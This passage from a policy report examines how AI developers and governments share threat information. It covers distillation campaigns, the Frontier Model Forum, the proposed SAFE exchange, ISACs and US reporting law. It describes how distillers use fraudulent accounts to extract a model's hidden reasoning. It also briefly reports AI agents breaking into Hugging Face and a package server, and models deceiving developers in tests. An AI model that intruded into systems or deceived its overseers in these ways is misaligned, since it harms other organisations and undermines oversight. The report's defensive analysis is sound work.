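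Some former officials and researchers want the state to do more than check. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more about security and that the law should require them to. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a business decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's original report, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting and buildings. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the government and industry to have SL5 available in case they need it.

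Thiergart has suggested a gentler approach, in which a developer that reaches a given level would get cheaper electricity or exemptions from some building regulations. Power and construction are among the main limits on how fast a developer can grow, so these rewards could make up for some of the time lost to meeting SL5. They would also make the choice of inspector more important, because a company that certified itself would be awarding itself the benefits.

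## Threat sharing between AI developers: the distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It can copy some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. In 2026, US developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a huge scale, and several of the US developers began comparing records to detect it.

### When distillation is allowed

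To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it. Adversarial distillation often relies on covert access and breaks the original developer's terms of use.

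Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. From the steps of a maths solution, the model they are training can learn a method that applies to other problems, rather than just one result. Developers usually hide much of this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to make the model reveal it. They may also have the model grade another model's answers, then use those grades in training.

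The new model can acquire these abilities without the original developer's safeguards. This is the main reason the US companies give for treating distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

### Why one developer sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese developers get around this through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models using large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

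A single request rarely looks suspicious. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest customers might. The pattern becomes visible only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Distillers also divide their work between companies. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes them using developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. The agencies believe distillers do this so that no single company can detect the whole operation.

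Some distillers buy conversations that proxy operators have saved, often without the users' knowledge, and send no requests themselves. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considered this harder to stop than direct attacks, because the developer can't ban a buyer who never had an account.

### What Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

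| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic said linked the campaign to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

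In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign. The letter accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the count to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so either the traffic grew very quickly or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

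At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person types that much, but an AI agent working for an honest customer might. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Outsiders can't fully check these attributions, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not its records. Several kinds of evidence pointing to the same company make a mistake less likely. The exact totals are less certain, because some accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that attributed a whole group of accounts to one company could overcount.

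### The response from China

When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. He may be right on both points, but neither would rule out the fake accounts. Martindale reported that by September the Chinese government was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

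### Reports from OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI told the US Congress in February that DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder. That month, Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. That is less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But each company can count only the requests it detects, so the figures don't show which company's models distillers copied most.

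OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking its encryption or entering a database.

The joint advisory supports the companies' general account. It states that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But some of its details are doubtful. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it would probably count as authorised under the Forum's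 definition.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry group, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

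- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Members can share threat indicators, which are signs of an attack such as an address, a file fingerprint or a pattern of account behaviour.
- **Worrying capabilities**, such as skill at hacking or at helping to develop biological weapons.

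The agreement is limited to major risks to national security and public safety, so a member that had only lost sales to a cheaper imitation would have little basis for using it. Distillation fits the agreement better when the distiller uses fraudulent accounts and the copied model could help people carry out serious attacks.

Little is publicly known about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that they had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The update does not say how many reports members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them.

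In its February account of the three campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation.

Anthropic described a fuller example of cooperation, which involved fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, using Claude to chat as fake users and other companies' models to produce pictures and suggested replies. The instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. Anthropic told the other developers what it had found and worked with them to disrupt the operation.

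### Comparing records at three developers

An example shows how much developers can gain by comparing records. Suppose the same 100,000 networks, belonging to companies, universities and proxy services, send requests to three developers. Ten of them are running distillation campaigns and look suspicious to all three. In any week, 1% of the other networks also look suspicious to each developer, for unrelated reasons.

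| Developers that must all find a network suspicious | Honest networks flagged | Campaigns flagged | Share of flagged networks that are campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Two | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Three | About 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

A developer acting alone would have to investigate about 1,010 networks to find ten campaigns, and banning them all would mostly punish honest customers. If three developers combine their records, almost all the flagged networks are campaigns, because the chance that an honest network looks suspicious to all three is 0.01³, or one in a million.

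This works so well only because an honest network flagged by one developer is no more likely to be flagged by the others. If 50 of the networks belonged to research groups that test AI models by sending every developer the same long list of questions, all three developers would flag them, and only about one in six networks on the final list would be running a campaign. Someone would still have to find out why each network behaved as it did.

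The comparison can also miss campaigns if a distiller uses a different proxy network for each developer, because the addresses would not match. The developers would then have to compare payment details, timing or the wording of requests, which can reveal more about honest customers.

### SAFE: sharing reports of AI agents' failures

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal appeared two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SAFE concentrates on incidents in which AI agents cause or nearly cause harm, while the Forum's exchange covers attacks on models, among other things. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft.

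Members would report cases in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information or kept probing a real target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

- Tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if their data has probably been exposed.
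- Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

A company would have to report an incident even if its agent had thought a real system was a simulation. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its package server. If these rules had been in force and this had counted as a near miss, OpenAI's report would have been due on Thursday 9 July, the first day covered by Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. But the report would have gone to SAFE in confidence, so it would have helped Hugging Face only if SAFE had passed on a warning immediately.

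SAFE would be much more open than the Forum. Anyone could read and comment on the draft. SAFE would invite cloud providers, independent researchers and companies that only use AI, as well as developers. Government agencies could observe but not control it. Individual reports would be confidential, but SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings based on them. The Forum publishes general guidance but restricts detailed information to its members.

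This openness works well for lessons from past failures, which are useful even to companies that will never face the original attacker. It works less well for live threat indicators, because a distiller could read a published detection rule and change its behaviour the same day. The two exchanges could therefore operate alongside each other. Amazon, a Forum member, joined the alliance on the day the SAFE draft appeared.

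Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable. He said in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that an agent's misbehaviour often involves no software flaw to number or patch, so the existing system for reporting flaws doesn't suit such cases.

But companies may hesitate to report their own near misses. SAFE would offer no formal legal protection for what they disclose, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it made the proposal. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", though companies that had already joined were probably more willing to share than most.

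### Security or commercial advantage?

Developers that keep their weights private gain commercially if governments become suspicious of cheaper open-weight rivals, many of them Chinese. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two fierce rivals were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which would hold back the companies it had accused.

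Critics also question whether distillation is theft. The Institute for Law & AI complained that discussions often assume it is. The original developer still has its model, and training on another model's answers is a standard technique. Fortune (2026) described a long-running international debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. US developers also face lawsuits over the books, articles and pictures they used to train their own models.

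The companies' best reply is that the campaigns rely on fraud, whatever one thinks of distillation. Anthropic says proxy services use stolen credit cards and access keys, which harms people with no part in the dispute. It also says its research found that distillation can contribute to dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. That finding would be more persuasive if an independent laboratory replicated it.

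Developers have a good case for sharing signs of stolen cards, stolen keys and fake accounts. The case for acting together against every customer who trains a model on answers from the developers' models is weaker, because that would look much more like competitors protecting a market. Even the Forum wants the government to clarify what antitrust law lets its members share.

### Customers' privacy

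A developer has to examine its customers' activity to detect distillation. Anthropic was able to trace requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek, which shows how much it can learn about a user. If developers shared whole conversations, a business that had trusted one developer with its plans could find that several of that developer's competitors had copies.

Developers can reduce this risk by sharing indicators instead of conversations. They could exchange lists of suspicious addresses and request more detail only where their records match. The Forum's progress update says its system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but does not mention customers' personal data. SAFE would have members preserve prompts, identities and credentials after an incident, so it would need strict rules on who could see them.

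The distillation campaigns also threaten privacy. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses. The conversations included the names, email addresses and company information of hundreds of people, many of whom had used services popular in the United States and Europe. Detecting such campaigns can therefore protect users' privacy, though it can also expose their information.

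Sharing could also make mistakes more serious. A research group that one developer wrongly bans can use another developer's model, but a shared list could shut it out of every participating developer's models. The joint advisory recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation might get worse answers and never learn why. Developers could limit the harm by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and by giving customers a way to appeal.

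### Who is left out

The Forum has six members, all large US companies. The joint advisory lists Grok among the distillers' targets, but Grok's developer is not a member. Smaller developers may need the information more, because they have fewer people to investigate suspicious accounts. Resellers that pass requests to many models are also outside the Forum, although they may see parts of a campaign that no developer can.

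The Forum plans to try sharing threat information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A small group has advantages, since its members can check one another's security and are less likely to leak a threat indicator to the people it describes. The Forum's executive director argued in testimony to a US House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new ones (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

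Open-weight developers need less help against distillation, because anyone can already download their models. But they could use the Forum's information on jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, and they can't get it without joining. SAFE would apply equally to open and private models, so it would fill part of this gap for incidents involving agents.

### Is sharing working?

Anthropic says other companies' observations supported some of its attributions, which is the best public evidence that sharing helps. No company has published how many campaigns it found through the Forum, how much sooner it found them or how many customers it wrongly banned.

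Developers were sharing information through the Forum by early April, yet the largest campaign Anthropic has measured took place between May and July. Sharing may have helped reveal that campaign or kept it from growing larger, but it didn't prevent it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports better results. Early evidence suggested that new methods Anthropic applied to Claude had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90–99%, so one company may be able to do a great deal alone. But at the scale of the Alibaba campaign, a 90% reduction would still leave distillers with about 15 million exchanges in three months, nearly as many as in the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February, and a 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million.

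Developers have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret. One Chinese laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. But the Forum could publish yearly totals of indicators shared, campaigns stopped and bans reversed without telling distillers how to avoid detection.

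## A government-backed exchange: the AI-ISAC and the law on sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange serves six companies. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for a much broader one, the AI-ISAC, which would spread warnings about AI threats to banks, power companies and other essential services. Any company that shares such warnings in the United States relies on a 2015 law that protects it from some lawsuits. By early December 2026 the AI-ISAC did not appear to have opened, and the law was due to expire on the 11th.

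### How an ISAC handles one report

Suppose a company that hosts AI models discovers that intruders have been copying its customers' prompts. If it belongs to an ISAC, its report would typically go through these steps:

1. The host sends the ISAC the network address the intruders used, the fingerprints of their files and the dates on which they were active.
2. The host leaves out its customers' names and prompts. If it wants to stay anonymous, the ISAC's analysts remove its name as well.
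3. The analysts compare the report with others they have received and check that the address doesn't belong to an innocent service.
4. A colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol, which the host chooses, limits how far the report may travel. Red restricts it to the people who receive it directly, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider security community. Clear sets no limit.
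5. The analysts send members an alert that explains what to look for and what to block.
6. Members search their own records. One that finds the same address can replace its passwords and tell the ISAC, which then knows that the attack goes beyond one company.

Anonymity makes the first reports easier to get, but it can also limit how much members share. Denise Anderson, who chairs the National Council of ISACs, told a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that banks were at first reluctant to put their names on reports to the financial industry's ISAC, and that this discouraged others from sharing. Members shared more when they saw who else was doing so. AI developers would find it harder to stay anonymous anyway, because there are only about five frontier developers and anyone reading an alert about an attack on one of them would have few companies to guess from.

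Members sometimes help each other recover from attacks, as well as exchanging alerts. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of US banks with traffic and accidentally hit a small Midwestern bank that shared its name with a large one. Anderson recalled that other members sent staff to help the small bank restart.

### What the government does with a report

Companies can report to CISA directly or through an ISAC. CISA works with companies through a partnership called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has a checklist for reports about AI systems, which covers the model's name, version and design, and any agents or outside platforms connected to it. If someone attacked the model with a prompt, CISA asks for the prompt and the model's response. It also asks how confident the company is in its findings, and accepts incomplete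 reports.

The list includes the external systems that the model could reach directly. This information would be especially useful after an agent escapes from a test, because it shows whom to warn.

CISA sorts incoming reports by urgency, checks them, removes identities and adds related information from other sources. Within the limits of the colour code, it may then pass them to companies, other agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. It can also notify victims and work with others to disrupt the attackers' infrastructure.

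A faster channel exists for simple indicators. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server that exchanges indicators with the government's server in real time. Most of the indicators come from government agencies. Real-time exchange matters against attackers as fast as OpenAI's agents. But many of the AI developers' most useful indicators are odd patterns of account behaviour, which a machine can't interpret as easily as it can block an address.

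CISA's playbook doesn't cover AI safety, which CISA defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. CISA expects companies to handle these risks through their own procedures. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is clearly a security matter, but a model that gives dangerous medical advice is a safety matter, and the playbook provides no channel for reporting it.

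### The AI-ISAC that the White House planned

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The department was to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert the operators of essential services.

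On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, described a "pre-decisional memo" with a couple of options still under discussion and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials wanted to avoid copying what private groups already did, and to design the centre well enough that the industry wouldn't later set up a parallel one.

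Private groups acted without waiting for the AI-ISAC. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was already 11 months old when Andersen spoke, and the proposal for SAFE followed in August. The government does not seem to have announced further progress on the AI-ISAC since February.

In July 2026 the White House launched a group narrower than the AI-ISAC, in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that advanced AI has found, so that they don't duplicate one another's work. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), President Trump had given the task to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. Of these, only the National Cyber Director's office was also on the list for the AI-ISAC. The group could do part of the AI-ISAC's work, but sharing flaws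 that developers find in their own laboratories is different from sharing reports of attacks.

A private organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a body based at the International Association of Certified ISAOs in Florida. (An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organisation, resembles an ISAC but need not serve one industry.) The announcement said the body would unite government, industry and researchers, but named no AI developer as a member. An "AI-ISAC" with a different executive director had appeared on the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity by April 2024, and it is unclear whether this was the same organisation. A company that wants to report an attack to the government should not assume that the Florida body is the centre in the Action Plan.

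### Does AI need its own centre?

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI doesn't need its own ISAC. IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, pointed out that attackers also use phishing and custom malware, yet nobody has created a separate ISAC for either. Existing centres look at all the threats their members face and can help them decide which to deal with first. They already discuss AI, exchange reports with one another and have trusted channels to the government, which officials can use now to share any intelligence they have about AI threats.

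IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and for the government's attention. Its argument is still strong for attacks carried out with AI. A hospital that receives AI-written phishing messages needs advice suited to hospitals, and the health industry's ISAC is well placed to give it.

The argument is weaker where AI systems are the target. Few companies hold frontier weights or have to detect distillation, and most members of a hospital or retail ISAC would have no use for details about either. AI developers can also see attacks on other industries that the victims miss. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gave the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, and CNAS concluded that AI companies and the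 government need to share more information.

A new centre might also give intelligence agencies one obvious place to send warnings for AI developers. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated this kind of sharing well above exchanges between companies. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an AI threat fusion centre. "Fusion centre" is the usual US term for an office that combines intelligence from several agencies.

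An AI group inside IT-ISAC, with a government liaison, could probably meet much of the need sooner than a new organisation. It would work only if the frontier developers joined and sent it information they now keep within the Forum.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is often called "CISA 2015", but Congress didn't create the agency called CISA until three years later. For cybersecurity purposes, the act lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting an attack.

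Its first protection is against liability. Under the U.S. Code, courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving threat indicators as the Act prescribes. To be protected when it reports to the government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The protection covers the sharing, not the breach. Mercor's contractors, for example, could still sue over the loss of their data even if Mercor had promptly told everyone how the attack worked.

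The second is an exemption from antitrust law, which normally makes competitors wary of exchanging information. The U.S. Code allows companies to exchange threat indicators without breaking that law. But the Act does not permit competitors to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists. AI developers therefore face less legal risk when they share suspicious network addresses than when they share the names of banned customers. If they agreed to refuse those customers, it could look like a boycott.

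Third, the public can't obtain shared indicators through freedom of information requests, and regulators can't use them for enforcement. A company that shares them also keeps its trade secret protection and the confidentiality of its legal advice. A regulator that learned the same facts in another way could presumably still act on them.

In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The Act also leaves existing contracts in force, so a developer must still keep any promise to its cloud provider not to discuss the provider's security. A developer that wants to warn others about a weakness in its host should therefore negotiate the right to do so before signing. The Act doesn't let the government demand information from anyone, or withhold indicators from companies because they send none back.

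### Which AI reports the Act covers

The Act has no provisions specific to AI, and CISA confirms that AI-related information is protected only if it fits the Act's general definitions. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it, but excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The U.S. Code (2024) defines a threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as suspicious probing, a security flaw or a method of defeating a security control.

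The table applies these definitions to the kinds of reports AI developers might want to share. A court could read several of them differently.

| Report | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address of someone trying to copy a model's weights | Yes | It identifies an attack on data in a computer system |
| Hidden text that makes an AI assistant reveal a customer database | Yes | It is a method of defeating a security control |
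| A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but one that doesn't protect a computer system or its data |
| Accounts that use stolen keys to distil a model | Probably | The stolen keys make the access unauthorised |
| Accounts under real names that distil a model against its terms of use | Doubtful | They may only be breaking a contract |
| An agent that breaks into another company | Probably | The definition covers actions and doesn't require a human attacker |
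| A model that lies to its developer during a test | Probably not | It hasn't tried to harm a computer system |

The gaps are greatest for reports of a model's own misbehaviour, which are what SAFE would collect. The Act would protect a developer that described how its agent got into Hugging Face, but probably not one that described how its agent had planned to get in and then stopped, though that report might be just as useful.

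Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he still wanted Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks. That argument may not satisfy a company's lawyers, who have to advise on a report within hours and can simply say no. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that several experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge. Those experts saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

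### Two lapses and a third deadline

The ten-year term Congress gave the Act ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It lapsed again for a few days until a spending law extended it to 30 September. At the start of September, another stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

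Long-term renewal has support from both parties. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without changes, and another version that would have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse. The House included an extension to 2035 in its defence bill in July. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to keep the extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

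It is hard to say how much damage the lapses did. During the first lapse, Andersen said in The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) that sharing had not fallen. Peters, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *congress seeks 10 year renewal of cyber threat sharing law*, said that without the full law, response and reporting times had slowed from 30 minutes to 24 hours. Andersen had reason to reassure people, and Peters was promoting a bill. Daniel is probably the best witness, because he saw little change among companies that already shared, even though he wants the law renewed. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

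That would be a particular problem for AI developers, most of whom are only now deciding what to share and with whom. Their lawyers can't plan around a law that may lapse every few months. Banks have exchanged reports for decades and can continue out of habit during a six-week gap. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that the legal risk rises most for sharing between private companies, which is how the Forum's members share.

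### Meetings without clear legal cover

The 2015 Act protects the sharing of threat indicators, but companies also need to discuss other things, such as which supplier worries them most. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave legal protection to these conversations when they took place between several companies and the government. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in 2025 and prepared a replacement called ANCHOR.

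The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reported that in February 2026 companies still had no confirmation that ANCHOR would protect them in the same way (FDD, 2026). Andersen said the new framework would explicitly address cybersecurity, which CIPAC never had, and would let CISA convene groups on particular topics. AI would be an obvious topic for such a group. But a developer's lawyers are unlikely to let staff speak freely there about weaknesses in a host's data centres if a court could later order the notes released.

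### A task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of essential services and civil society groups. It set the auditing deadline under the White House Accord. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was not part of the task force.

On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose flaws and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. Members also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. They adopted no rule and created no new protection.

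CISA's absence makes both jobs harder. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA already has the contacts, the AI checklist and the systems for receiving reports. The 2015 Act also ties liability protection to the Department of Homeland Security's channel, so a company that answered the task force's call by writing to another department might have less protection than it expected.

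One proposal would give CISA a central role again. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside the 16 existing sectors, with CISA as lead agency. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new sector would include data centres, chips, the platforms that serve models, and the models and their weights. It would therefore cover most of a developer's host infrastructure. Designation brings free services such as help after an attack and real-time threat intelligence.

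Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected frontier models to get this status eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. The space and cloud industries have asked for the same status, and agencies would have to divide limited resources among more industries.

### Compulsory reporting in California and the EU

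All of this sharing is voluntary. Legal protection removes one reason for a company to stay silent, but it doesn't stop the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues described. Governments can deal with that only by making some reports compulsory.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2015 Act | Nobody | Threat indicators and defensive measures | None |
| US incident-reporting act of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the detailed rule takes effect | Major cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
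| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the US rule, and Bureaucracy Times reported that the text had been under White House review since 1 October 2026. If AI became a critical infrastructure sector, the rule could eventually apply to developers and their hosts too.

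California's law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A foreign state could therefore steal a frontier model and use it quietly, and the developer might never have to tell California. The EU's code is stricter about theft. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it explicitly includes the copying of weights.

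OpenAI's July incident seems to have injured nobody, so California's law probably didn't require a report. If the EU's code applied to these tests, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, five days after it learned of its agents' role, to report the attack on Hugging Face, and it had already told the public by then. If the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's package server counted as a serious breach, a report on that would have been due by 10 July, during the attack. As with SAFE, that earlier report would have helped Hugging Face only if the recipients had passed on a warning at once.

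Compulsory reports are better for learning how often incidents happen and whether developers are hiding them. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, and a clear duty to report would make that harder. The Congressional Research Service made a similar distinction between the two US laws. The 2015 Act allows continual sharing in every direction, which may prevent an attack, whereas the 2022 Act produces occasional reports to the government about attacks that have already happened.

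Congress could combine the two approaches. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might require some companies, such as cloud providers and security firms, to share threat information under the 2015 Act. Developers would benefit a lot, because a host can see attacks on many tenants but has little reason to tell them unless the law requires it. But a host facing penalties for not reporting might report everything, and analysts who receive thousands of trivial alerts can easily miss an important one.

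## Pooling AI for defence: Project Glasswing and the August 2026 letter

Sharing threat reports mostly helps companies defend against attacks that someone has already tried. Companies can also find and fix flaws in the software they all use before anyone attacks it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to do this with AI.

### Why Anthropic held a model back

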